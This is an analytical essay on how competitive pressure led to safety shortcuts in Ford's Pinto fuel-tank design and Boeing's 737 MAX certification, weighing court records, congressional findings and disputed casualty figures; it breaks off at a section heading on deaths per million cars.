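# Catch-up pressure and safety shortcuts in the Boeing 737 MAX and the Ford Pinto

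## Two incumbents and the rivals that overtook them

The Ford Pinto was a subcompact car that Ford sold in North America from 1970 to 1980 to compete with small imports. Ford's own smaller models of the 1960s, such as the Falcon, had six-cylinder engines and were in a larger class than the Volkswagen Beetle, the Toyota Corolla or the Datsun 510. As the decade went on, more buyers who wanted something smaller and cheaper went to foreign makers. Ford hurried the Pinto into production in about two years and built more than three million. The fuel tank sat between the rear axle and the bumper, where some rear-end collisions tore it open and the fuel caught fire. Around 117 lawsuits followed. In June 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and near-identical Mercury Bobcats. Indiana prosecuted the company for reckless homicide, but the jury acquitted it. People still dispute how many deaths the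 tank's design caused, and whether the Pinto was any worse than other small cars of its day.

Boeing's 737 had been in service since 1968 when Airbus, its chief competitor, launched the A320neo in December 2010. This was the existing A320 with new engines, which promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had been studying an all-new replacement for the 737, but in August 2011, after American Airlines turned to Airbus, Boeing instead announced the MAX, a 737 with new engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, approved it in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six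 minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. On both flights a false sensor reading had set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the grounding in the United States lasted twenty months. By 2019 the A320neo family held about 60 per cent of the market it shared with the MAX.

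Ford and Boeing were both incumbents, meaning established firms with a product that a rival's new one threatens. Catch-up pressure is the commercial pressure on such a firm to answer the rival before customers leave. A firm takes a safety shortcut when it drops, weakens or delays a safety test, feature, review or warning to save time or money. The motive matters because a dangerous design can also result from an honest mistake. For example, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated when it should not. Relying on that figure was a shortcut if someone at Boeing learned it was doubtful and left it alone to protect the schedule, but not if the engineers trusted it in good faith.

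### Three ways that pressure can act

Business-ethics teachers and, more recently, writers on AI risk have used the two cases as warnings about haste, but haste can cause harm in quite different ways.

Catch-up pressure most obviously leaves less time for review. Engineers can only test a product once it exists, so crash tests, flight tests and safety analyses come late in a programme, and a fixed launch date cuts the time for whatever comes last. Where this happened, the record should contain evidence that the firm skipped tests, shortened them or ran them after the product was on sale.

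Pressure can also close off design options early, which can make a product dangerous even if nobody skips a test. A California appeal court described the Pinto in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) as "a rush project" in which styling came before engineering and dictated it more than usual. Normally, market surveys and preliminary engineering studies come before styling. When styling comes first, an engineer who finds a problem with the fuel tank finds it after the company has settled the shape of the body. Boeing was constrained by its earlier choice to keep the old 737 airframe. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the MAX's larger engines had to go further forward and higher on the wing, which made the aircraft more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS to counter this tendency.

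Sometimes people in a firm know about a danger, but those who could stop the programme never hear of it, or hear a softened version. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented a similar problem at Boeing. In 2016 a Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA's interests raised concerns inside the company about MCAS firing repeatedly and about how faulty sensor data would affect it, but he did not pass them on to the FAA. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had also taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers, and had no legal duty to. These were failures to inform the regulator, which is a separate matter from how much Boeing's own senior managers heard.

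The distinction matters because an extra six months would do a lot for a programme that is short of testing time. It would do much less for one whose basic layout is already fixed, and perhaps nothing for one in which engineers have learned to keep quiet. Even a company with no competitor can have these problems, since it can still set itself a foolish deadline or punish people who report bad news.

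### How a new car and a new airliner won approval

An American carmaker can put a new model on sale without a regulator's permission, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicle types (*New Manufacturers Handbook*, 2026). Under the Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the federal government writes safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. The government published the first standards in February 1967. The law requires manufacturers to exercise "reasonable care" when they certify, and NHTSA also runs compliance tests, a programme it dates to 1968. Manufacturers must also notify owners of any safety-related defect and fix it, a duty separate from meeting the standards.

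When the Pinto went on sale in September 1970, Standard 301, the federal standard on fuel leakage in crashes, covered only frontal impacts. Regulators had proposed a rear-impact test in January 1969, but no such requirement applied until the 1977 models. Ford could therefore truthfully certify the early Pinto, yet NHTSA declared its fuel system defective in 1978, a finding that Ford rejected. The lack of a rear-impact rule helps Ford's defence, since the company broke no federal requirement, but it also means that no outside examiner checked how the hurried design performed in rear impacts before the car went on sale.

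Before an airliner can enter service, the FAA examines its design and, if it complies, issues a type certificate. When a manufacturer changes a type that already has a certificate, the FAA can amend the existing one, and Boeing took this lighter route. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule is meant to have the applicant evaluate the change and its effects on the aircraft without certifying the whole aircraft again. When the present approach was introduced in 2000, the US Department of Transportation explained that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones, and that the rule change would apply the latest standards to significant changes as far as practicable.

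The details are in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations). By default, the change and every area it affects must meet the standards in force on the day of the application. The applicant may use an older standard in three situations:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.
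- The FAA finds that the change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- The FAA finds that meeting the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety, or would be impractical.

A manufacturer must seek a new type certificate only if a change is so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation of compliance". Much depends on how the FAA interprets phrases like this, and their meanings are still unsettled. In July 2026 an advisory group, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, asked the FAA in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) to define "does not contribute materially to the level of safety" and to revise its definition of "impractical".

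Boeing's application listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous 737, including 94 changes to aircraft systems, and mentioned MCAS briefly. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a "significant product level change", so Boeing had to meet current standards or argue for exceptions item by item. The old 737 flight deck did not meet the current standard for crew alerting. Since 1982 new airliners have commonly had a display that shows faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. An internal Boeing presentation from June 2012, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. It proposed arguing that compliance was impractical. The FAA agreed, and the MAX went into service without the display.

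Even official reviewers disagree about whether the lighter route made the aircraft less safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but that the process dealt poorly with the cumulative effect of many changes, interactions between systems, and human factors. A special committee set up by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who all said that a new type certificate would not have led to more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect".

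Both sides may be partly right. MCAS was new, so it fell within the FAA's review on either route, and a fresh certificate would not obviously have exposed its flaws. But the alerting system is hard to reconcile with the special committee's sweeping answer. An applicant for a new certificate could not have used the changed-product exception, and some experts think the modern display would have reduced the confusion on the two flight decks.

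Aircraft and car regulation also differ less than they appear to. The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's own employees, so in both industries the regulator relied on what the firm chose to investigate and report.

### The test for each case

In both cases, the order of events alone can't show that a rival's advance led to a rush and then to deaths. A stricter test is to ask, for each important decision, what the firm knew at the time, what the alternative would have cost, and whether the firm would have acted differently without the rival.

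Any claim about what a firm knew should specify who in it knew, and when, because a memo in an engineer's files does not prove that a vice-president had read it. The court in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* set out the facts in the light most favourable to the side that had won at trial, as appeal courts do, so its account of Ford's knowledge is one a jury was entitled to believe rather than a neutral history. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, which makes its report very strong evidence of who wrote what. But the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its harsher judgements on motive are theirs.

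In 2011 the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that a new airliner would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Those figures help compare the two programmes, but they leave out time, which was scarcer than money because Boeing did not expect a new aircraft until towards the end of the decade. They also don't explain why MCAS took its readings from one angle-of-attack sensor (a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) when the aircraft already had two. Pressure from a rival may well explain the choice of new engines over a new aircraft and have little to do with the choice of a single sensor, where much less money was at stake.

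The last question can't be answered directly, because nobody can rerun 1968 without Volkswagen or 2011 without Airbus. Indirect evidence can come from what the firm was planning before the rival moved, what other firms did under similar pressure, and how the same firm behaved on its other products. Boeing's 787 Dreamliner weakens the case for blaming the A320neo alone. It was a new design, not a hurried revision, yet regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires. Accident investigators then found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA, much as the House committee's staff later did with the MAX. The comparison is imperfect, since the 787 was also under schedule and cost pressure.

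The Ford case presents a similar difficulty. Ford put the Pinto's tank where American makers of subcompacts generally put theirs at the time, so it might have chosen the same place even without a rushed schedule. More time might have changed the structure around the tank and Ford's willingness to pay to strengthen it.

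## Ford's hurried development of the Pinto and its fuel tank

Imports took about 10 per cent of new-car sales in the United States in 1959. Alarmed, American carmakers responded with compacts such as the Falcon, and by 1962 the imports' share had fallen to about 5 per cent. It then rose again, passing 10 per cent in 1968 and reaching roughly 15 per cent in 1970, when Ford launched the Pinto. Volkswagen sold more than half a million cars in the country in 1968. Japanese carmakers sold far fewer, but Toyota's sales rose from about 6,400 in 1965 to about 71,000 in 1968, and Datsun was growing quickly behind it.

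Ford's managers argued for two years over whether to build a subcompact, according to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the article that made the car notorious. Semon Knudsen, Ford's president, wanted to leave small cars to others because Ford made good money on medium and large ones. Lee Iacocca, the vice-president behind the successful Mustang, argued that Volkswagen and the Japanese would take the whole subcompact market if Ford stayed out. Iacocca won, and people at Ford came to call the Pinto "Lee's car".

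Iacocca wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000. It went on sale at $1,919, within $80 of the Beetle's price and about $170 below the price Chevrolet had announced for its own new subcompact, according to the textbook chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* (2006). The lightest 1971 model weighed about 2,015 pounds, slightly over the target.

In *Engineering the Pinto*, the Ford executive Olsen (1971) listed the car's objectives as very small size, low cost of ownership, and superiority over other subcompacts in appearance, comfort, handling and performance. Mother Jones noted that the list omitted safety. The omission proves little by itself, since Olsen was presenting a finished car's attractions to other engineers. The paper is better evidence of how much new work the car needed. Ford had to develop a new body, seats, front suspension, steering and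 manual transmission, and many smaller components.

### Twenty-five months against forty-three

Most accounts of the Pinto include the claim that Ford developed it in 25 months instead of the usual 43. The earliest known source is a Mother Jones article, which put the normal time "from conception to production" at about 43 months and the Pinto's schedule at just under 25, without giving a source for either number. Later journalists, ethics teachers and a former Ford recall coordinator repeated both figures. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* has a chart comparing the two schedules stage by stage, but it also comes from the magazine. These repetitions therefore add very little evidence for the original claim.

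The known dates only partly fit the figure of 25 months from conception to production. Planning began in the summer of 1967, about three years before production started in August 1970. Ford's Product Planning Committee recommended the car in December 1968, and the board approved it in January 1969, 19 months before production. The car went on sale on 11 September 1970. Counting back 25 months from August 1970 gives July 1968, which agrees with the appeal court's statement in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* that Ford began designing the car in 1968. The figure is therefore reasonable for design and tooling together, but conception came about a year earlier.

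The 43-month figure is a bigger problem, because nobody seems to have shown when the count begins. If it begins at first planning, the comparable figure for the Pinto is roughly 37 months, and Ford saved about six months instead of eighteen.

The magazine's chronology also contains a mistake. Iacocca became president of Ford in December 1970, three months after the Pinto went on sale, but in the article he begins the rush programme almost immediately after becoming president. The article is better evidence of what people at Ford remembered and resented than of when things happened.

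The Pinto's schedule was still short. The judges in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, who had the record of a six-month trial, called the car a rush project without using the figures of 25 and 43 months. But how short the schedule was compared with those of other cars of the time is much less certain than these commonly cited figures suggest.

### Why late changes were expensive

Tooling means making the dies, presses and fixtures that turn sheet metal into a particular car. Mother Jones reported that it took about 18 months, regardless of the rest of the schedule. A carmaker would normally wait until the engineering was nearly finished, because changing the design after tooling starts can mean scrapping a tool and waiting for a new one. Eighteen months before August 1970 is February 1969, the month after the board approved the Pinto. If the figure is right, Ford had to start tooling almost immediately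 and finish engineering the car while toolmakers were already working. Ford spent $200 million on the tooling, according to *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*.

Doing the styling first made this worse, because the engineers inherited a short rear end. The encyclopedia entry *Ford Pinto Case* suggests it may have been modelled on the Mustang's. Making more room behind the axle would have meant changing the styling as well as the tooling. Moving the tank would also have meant large changes to other parts of the car. When Ford engineers looked at moving the tanks on the company's cars, they expected "major tearup" of the rear and centre floor, extra structure at the back and a new tank.

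Other changes, such as a plastic shield in front of the tank or a rubber liner inside it, would have left the outside of the car alone and seem unlikely to have required replacing the main body tools. The tooling argument is therefore strong for only some of the possible remedies.

When Ford first learned of the problem also matters. According to Mother Jones, crash tests exposed the weak tank when tooling was already well under way and it was too late. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* describes earlier tests. In early 1969, about a year and a half before the launch, Ford engineers took three Capris, a European Ford with its tank above the rear axle. They rebuilt the backs to resemble the planned Pinto, with the tank behind the axle. When they backed one into a wall at 17.8 mph, the tank's welds split, the filler pipe came out and the tank fell off the car. The floor welds also opened, so fuel could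 have reached the cabin. In two more tests, a moving barrier hit a car at 21 mph, and fuel leaked both times.

Ford had a warning in early 1969, just as tooling had to begin, when changes were still relatively cheap. The warning came from a modified Capri rather than a Pinto, so a cautious engineer might have wanted better evidence before asking for a new body. Still, the claim that the bad news arrived too late to act on is doubtful.

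### How a rear impact led to a fire

The sheet-metal tank held about 11 gallons of petrol, and two metal straps held it to the underside of the car behind the rear axle. The differential, a set of gears that divides the engine's power between the rear wheels, was in the middle of the axle. Its metal housing had an exposed flange and a row of bolt heads, close enough to puncture the tank if it moved forward. The filler pipe ran from the left side of the body down to the tank. A bracket fixed the pipe's upper part to the body panel, but its lower end only slid into a sealed hole in the tank.

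In a car with more length behind the rear axle, the metal there can fold and absorb much of a collision before anything reaches the fuel tank. Engineers call this length crush space, and the Pinto had only 9 or 10 inches of it. The appeal court described the bumper as little more than a chrome strip. The rear structure also lacked the two lengthwise side members, called hat sections, and the connecting cross-members that all cars from Ford's overseas operations had.

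When another vehicle hit the Pinto from behind, the rear end folded and pushed the tank forward against the differential, where the flange or a bolt could pierce it. The body and the tank moved by different amounts, which could pull out the filler pipe and leave a hole. If the seams between the rear wheel wells and the floor also split, fuel could get into the passenger compartment. A spark from scraping metal was enough to light it. The doors also jammed in some of Ford's tests, which would have trapped people inside.

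A few months after the launch, Ford crashed a standard Pinto backwards into a concrete wall at 21 mph. The engineer H. P. Snider reported that the rear crushed by 18 inches in 91 milliseconds (reproduced in *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*). Eighteen inches is nearly twice the crush space the car had.

The plaintiffs' expert in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* described the same sequence in a crash on a California freeway. On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto with a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A faulty carburettor float flooded the engine, and the car stalled in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire on impact. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns over his whole body.

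The Galaxie had been travelling at 50 to 55 mph and, according to the plaintiffs' evidence, had braked to between 28 and 37 mph before it hit the Pinto. Ford's main argument at trial was that the driver had not slowed and had hit the Pinto at more than 50 mph. Both sides had a lot of evidence. The appeal court's opinion gives only the lower speeds because the court had to take the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. If the jury had believed Ford about the speed, the design of the tank would have mattered far less, since few small cars of the time could have been hit at 50 mph without leaking fuel.

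### Ford's crash tests

Ford used two kinds of rear-impact test. In a moving-barrier test, a heavy wheeled block runs into the back of a stationary car. In a fixed-barrier test, a cable pulls the car backwards into a wall. The fixed-barrier test is harsher at the same speed, because in the moving-barrier test some of the energy goes into pushing the car forward.

A car absorbs less energy when a moving barrier hits it than when it backs into a wall at the same speed. If a rigid barrier of mass *M* hits a car of mass *m* at speed *v*, and the two move off together, the car's structure absorbs ½ × *Mm*/(*M* + *m*) × *v*². In a crash into a wall at the same speed, it absorbs ½*mv*². If the barrier is twice as heavy as the car, the first amount is two-thirds of the second, so a 21 mph hit from the barrier is about as severe as backing into a wall at 17 mph. A collision between two cars is milder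 still, because both of them crumple. People at the time treated hitting a wall at 21.5 mph as roughly equal to a 35 mph crash between cars.

The appeal court described the following tests. "Mechanical" prototypes had the planned car's working parts but not its appearance.

| Vehicle | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical prototypes | Moving barrier, 21 mph | Tank pushed forward and punctured, with a leak above the proposed federal limit |
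| Production Pinto | Fixed barrier, 21 mph | Filler neck torn from the tank; puncture from a bolt head on the differential housing |
| 1971 Pinto prototype | Fixed barrier, 21.5 mph | Filler neck separated; puncture from the exposed bolt heads |
| Vehicles with a rubber bladder in the tank | Fixed barrier, 21 mph | No leak from punctures |
| Pinto with two added side members | Fixed barrier, 20 mph | No leak |
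| Vehicles with the tank above the axle | Fixed barrier, 31 mph | Passed |

The opinion compares these results with proposed federal rules that would have required cars to survive a fixed-barrier crash at 20 mph from 1972 and at 30 mph from 1973. Regulators proposed those rules only in August 1970, the month production began. In January 1969 they had proposed a milder test, a 20 mph moving-barrier crash, which Ford publicly supported. That test is therefore the fairer standard for most of the Pinto's development.

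Ford could fairly complain that regulators had raised the standard late, but the Pinto also failed at about the speed Ford had already accepted as reasonable. The mechanical prototypes leaked when the barrier hit them at 21 mph. On 15 December 1970, Ford hit a finished Pinto with a moving barrier at 19.5 mph, and the filler pipe pulled out, according to *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*.

The tests do not show how the engineers interpreted the results. In their report on a November 1970 crash test, they said their purpose was to develop a test procedure and collect baseline data, and they recorded "excessive" leakage without any sign of alarm. Some Ford engineers thought the data were inconclusive or doubted that real accidents would involve such forces. Others later said that they had been worried but had kept it to themselves.

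### The changes Ford could have made

The appeal court listed ten changes that would have made the fuel system safer, with a cost per car for each.

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Lengthwise side members | $2.40 |
| Cross-members | $1.80 |
| One shock-absorbing "flak suit" around the tank | $4.00 |
| Tank within a tank, placed above the axle | $5.08 to $5.79 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
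| Tank above the axle with a protective barrier | $9.95 |
| Rear axle with a smooth differential housing | $2.10 |
| Shield between the differential housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |

The court treated five of these changes as the basic remedy: side members, cross-members, a smooth housing, a better bumper and the extra crush space. Together they cost $15.30. The court accepted that a Pinto with all five would have been safe when hit by a car the size of the Galaxie at 34 to 38 mph. Adding a bladder, an inner tank or a shield would have raised that to between 40 and 45 mph. With the tank above the axle, the car would have been safe at 50 mph or more.

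Spending $15.30 on each of the roughly 352,000 Pintos of the first model year would have cost about $5.4 million and added less than 1 per cent to the price of each car.

These estimates come from one side of a lawsuit, and some are less certain than they appear. A figure of about $10 for moving the tank appeared in a February 1971 study of a different, larger Ford, which the company said had nothing to do with the Pinto. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that the study's numbers also applied to the Pinto. Witnesses disagreed about whether a bladder was practical in the early 1970s, when no production car had one. The court lists the shield at $2.35, while *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* gives 22 cents for a polyethylene one. The court's list has no separate entry for retooling or delaying the launch, which could have been the largest expense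 for any change to the body.

The case for the side members is still strong. They were ordinary metal parts that Ford already used on other cars, they cost $2.40, and a Pinto that had them passed a test the standard car failed. The smooth differential housing and the cross-members were also conventional. Without the crush space, which needed a longer body or a smaller boot, the basic package cost $8.90.

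### Who knew, and what they decided

According to the account the appeal court accepted, as the car neared production, the engineers responsible for each component signed off to their supervisors, who signed off to theirs. The vice-presidents Robert Alexander and Harold MacDonald then approved the car, and Iacocca gave the final approval. The court concluded that the crash test results had been passed up the same chain and that the people who approved production knew of them.

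Much of this came from Copp, who testified that the highest level of management went ahead knowing that the tank could rupture at low speed and that cheap remedies existed. He said they did so because Ford would save money by omitting or delaying the remedies. He also described conversations with two engineers on the project, one in late 1968 or early 1969 and the other later. Both were worried about the fuel system and complained that management would not change the design if the change cost money.

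Copp was not a neutral witness, because Ford had pushed him into early retirement in 1976. He said it was for speaking out about safety, while Ford cited absences and poor work. But his testimony had some support. Mr Kennedy, who succeeded him as head of crash testing, admitted sending the test results to his superiors. The chassis engineers had also requested two of the tests to demonstrate the case for moving the tank above the axle, which suggests they were trying to persuade someone.

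The documents the court relied on are more awkward, because the important ones date from after the launch. On 23 September 1970, twelve days after the Pinto went on sale, Ford's chassis design office called it the smallest car line and the one "with most difficulty in achieving compliance" with the proposed rules. In April 1971 MacDonald chaired a meeting that considered a report on the cost of complying with them. The report said that cars with flat tanks under the luggage floor might need a $4 flak suit or an $8 bladder, and recommended waiting until 1976 to add either. The court's opinion gives the saving from waiting as $20.9 million in one place and $10.9 million where it quotes the report directly.

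The case that senior managers knew before the launch therefore rests on testimony and on inference from the sign-off process, while there are documents for the months afterwards. The evidence is also weaker for the most senior managers. According to the opinion, Alexander admitted to Copp that he knew of the results, and MacDonald chaired the April 1971 meeting. The opinion cites nothing comparable for Iacocca, whose knowledge the court inferred from his place at the end of the sign-off chain. An unnamed Ford engineer told Mother Jones that nobody would have dared to tell Iacocca, because that person "would have been fired". If so, the court was wrong about what Iacocca knew, though fear of him would hardly excuse how he ran the programme.

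Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, use original documents and interviews to argue that no one at Ford decided to market an unsafe vehicle, and that the Pinto was the routine product of separate departments. This seems plausible for the period before the launch, when each engineer was approving one component and Ford had no rear-impact standard to meet.

Haste is a less convincing explanation for Ford's decisions in 1971, when it had test results from the finished car and a list of possible remedies with prices. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* reports that a confidential memo of 26 October 1971 ruled out additional improvements to the 1973 and later Pintos until "required by law". Ford did decide to bring its 1973 cars up to the 20 mph moving-barrier test, mainly by changing the filler neck and adding minor strengthening. But identifiable people had considered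 doing more and had chosen to wait. Ford built Gray's car in the same month as the memo.

### The verdict and the damages

In February 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Gray's family received about $660,000 in compensation but could not claim punitive damages, because California did not allow them in wrongful-death cases.

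To award punitive damages, the jury had to find malice. Under California law, conscious disregard of the probability of injuring people counted as malice, even without intent to hurt anyone. Ford asked the judge to tell the jury that it needed "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, but the judge refused, so the plaintiffs had to meet only the ordinary civil standard. The finding carries less weight than a criminal conviction would, and the jury did not have to decide whether anyone had rushed the car's development.

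The trial judge thought $125 million was too much because it was 44 times the compensation, and he ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million. He did not think the award was beyond Ford's means, since the company's profit in a single recent quarter was more than twice as large.

In May 1981 the appeal court upheld both the finding and the reduction. It called the conduct of Ford's management "reprehensible in the extreme" and thought a substantial award necessary because the official penalties were so small. Federal fines for a related series of safety violations were capped at $800,000. The reduced award was about 1.4 times Grimshaw's compensation, or roughly 0.05 per cent of Ford's net worth and 0.4 per cent of its 1976 profit (the opinion misstates both percentages as about a tenth of these figures).

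### What haste explains and what the targets explain

The Pinto's rear end was short mainly because Ford developed the car in a hurry, and with another year Ford might well have built a longer car. Eight more inches would have brought the crush space to 17 or 18 inches, about as far as the rear folded in Snider's test. Adding those inches in early 1968 would have required an argument with the stylists, but by late 1969 Ford would have needed new tools and probably missed the launch.

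Ford would probably have put the tank in the same place even with more time. It put tanks under the luggage floor on nearly all its American cars, including those it had not designed in a rush. A Ford engineer told Mother Jones that the real issue was luggage space, since a tank above the axle would have left room for only one set of golf clubs. That position would also have been very awkward in the hatchback and the estate, and some people at Ford thought it more dangerous. MacDonald, whose father had died in a fuel-tank fire, worried that it put the petrol closer to the passengers and that objects in the boot might pierce the tank.

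The missing side members, the exposed bolts and the weak bumper seem to have resulted from the price and weight targets. Fixing them would not have needed a long investigation. Each fix would have added a few dollars, and some would have added weight to a car that was already over its limit. The price target did not strictly rule out the fixes, though, because the Pinto, at $1,919, was $81 under it, and the basic package cost $15.30. Ford seems to have had a habit of refusing every small addition, on the theory that buyers of cheap cars notice $25.

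After the Pinto went on sale in September 1970, Ford had no launch deadline to meet and knew more about the tank than before, but it still put off most of the remedies. The existing tooling was an obstacle to some of them, but much less so to a liner or a shield. The launch deadline cannot explain Ford's decisions after the Pinto went on sale, including how it built Gray's car a year later.

Catch-up pressure could still be responsible through the Pinto's price, which Iacocca based on the Beetle's. A company that was not trying to catch up with Volkswagen might have spent the $15.30. But the delay that Ford's engineers recommended in April 1971 covered every affected car the company made, including large ones that did not compete with the Beetle and had no 2,000-pound limit. For those cars, at least, competition with small imports does not explain why Ford was putting off safety equipment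 to save money.

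## The dispute over how dangerous the Pinto was

Ford put off inexpensive changes to the Pinto's fuel system, but it is much harder to say how many people died as a result. Published figures range from 27 deaths to 900. The highest come from *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones article by the journalist Mark Dowie. The lowest comes from NHTSA's 1978 investigation, and academics cited it in the 1990s when they argued that much of the story was a myth.

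### The case against Ford

Dowie accused Ford of knowingly selling a firetrap because a calculation had shown that deaths would cost less than a repair. His evidence of what Ford knew starts before the Pinto existed. In July 1965 Ford's president, Arjay Miller, told a Senate subcommittee that his Lincoln had burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. Miller said Ford was testing a fabric fuel tank and would put it in standard cars if it worked.

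According to Dowie, Ford ran eleven rear-impact tests before Pinto production began, at an average of 31 mph, and only three cars kept their tanks intact. All three had been modified with a plastic baffle between the tank and the differential, a piece of steel between the tank and the bumper, or a rubber bladder inside the tank. The baffle cost about a dollar and weighed a pound. Ford left it out until the 1977 models, when a federal rear-impact standard first applied. A 1977 Pinto with the baffle passed NHTSA's test. The agency's engineer had expected it to fail and noticed no other change from the year before.

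This is the best evidence in the article, because it suggests that a trivial part made the difference on a production car. But Dowie himself noted that the test car came from Ford's plant in Ontario and may have been better made than the American cars, because Canada already had strict rear-collision rules. Ford said there was no difference between them.

Mother Jones also described how Ford had fought the federal standard. Ford first argued that car fires were rare. When studies for the government found about 400,000 car fires a year, Ford argued that rear-end collisions were rare, and later that the victims would have died from the impact anyway. NHTSA spent months or years answering each argument. Ford also said it would need 43 months to make the design changes, the same time Dowie gave for developing an entire car.

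The magazine, the campaigners and the plaintiffs shared much of their information, so their criticisms of the Pinto were not independent of one another. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*, a history by the consumer group that first petitioned for a recall, Dowie worked from documents in the group's files. Lawyers who were suing Ford had supplied information to the group. Harley Copp, the former Ford executive who testified in the Grimshaw case, later said that he had also been a major source for Dowie's article.

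The weakest part of the article is the death toll. Dowie called 500 burn deaths a conservative estimate and thought the figure could be as high as 900, but he did not explain where either number came from. Both are hard to reconcile with other figures, including one he cited himself, from a study that put deaths in car fires at more than 3,000 a year. Gary Schwartz, a law professor who reviewed the case in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), found that about 15 per cent of fatal fire crashes were rear-end collisions and that Pintos made up 1.9 per cent of cars on the road in 1975 and 1976. At those rates, a typical car with the Pinto's share of the fleet would have had eight or nine deaths a year in rear-end fires. Five hundred deaths in seven years would average more than eight times that many a year, even though there were far fewer Pintos on the road at the start.

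### Ford's cost-benefit memo

The calculation that made the article famous comes from *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*, a seven-page Ford paper written by Grush and Saunby in 1973. They compared the cost of fitting a safety device to a year's new vehicles with the value of the harm it would prevent each year.

| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
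| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the device** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

On these figures, the device cost almost three times what it was worth. If everything else stays the same, costs equal benefits when 180*V* + $13.5 million = $137.5 million, where *V* is the value of one life. That makes *V* about $689,000, or 3.4 times the value Ford used.

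Ford's figure of $200,000 for a life came from NHTSA, which had set the value at $200,725 in 1972, although Mother Jones reported that the car industry had pressed the agency to produce such a number. The count of injuries is more doubtful. Grush and Saunby assumed one serious burn for each death, whereas Andrew McGuire of the Northern California Burn Center told the magazine that the ratio was about ten to one. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefit rises to $158 million, which is more than the cost of fitting the device. The benefit exceeds the cost once there are more than about eight injuries for each death. If McGuire's ratio included minor burns, though, it may be too high for this calculation, because $67,000 would be too much for many of them.

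Dowie also objected to the $11 figure, since Ford had a confidential estimate of $5.08 for a rubber bladder. The difference matters less than he thought, because at $5.08 a vehicle the total cost would be $63.5 million, still more than the benefit Ford calculated. The benefit would have exceeded the cost only if the price had been below $3.96 a vehicle.

### What the memo was for

Ford wrote the memo to persuade NHTSA to drop or weaken a proposed rule. The $11 device was meant to limit fuel leaks when a vehicle rolled over, and the 12.5 million vehicles were all the cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year. The calculation did not cover the Pinto's tank in a rear-end collision. Ford did it about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it can't have guided the original design.

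The memo's sums were NHTSA's values for the cost to society, not estimates of what Ford would pay in court. Grimshaw's compensation alone was about 42 times the memo's value for a serious burn. The memo also counted General Motors' cars, which a firm weighing its own lawsuits would be unlikely to do.

Dowie reported that Ford had sent the memo to Washington as part of its lobbying. But he also wrote that Ford had waited eight years to change the Pinto because of an internal cost-benefit analysis, and people remembered this second claim. Fortune (2015) still said that Ford had known of the problem and calculated that it would be cheaper not to fix it. The Center for Auto Safety gives much the same account.

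Schwartz was right that people had exaggerated the famous rollover memo's role in Ford's decisions. But Ford did use the memo to oppose a rule that, by the company's own estimate, would have prevented 180 deaths a year. A less famous report from April 1971 is better evidence that Ford put money ahead of the Pinto's safety. It recommended waiting until 1976 to add a flak suit or bladder and calculated the savings.

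### Deaths per million cars

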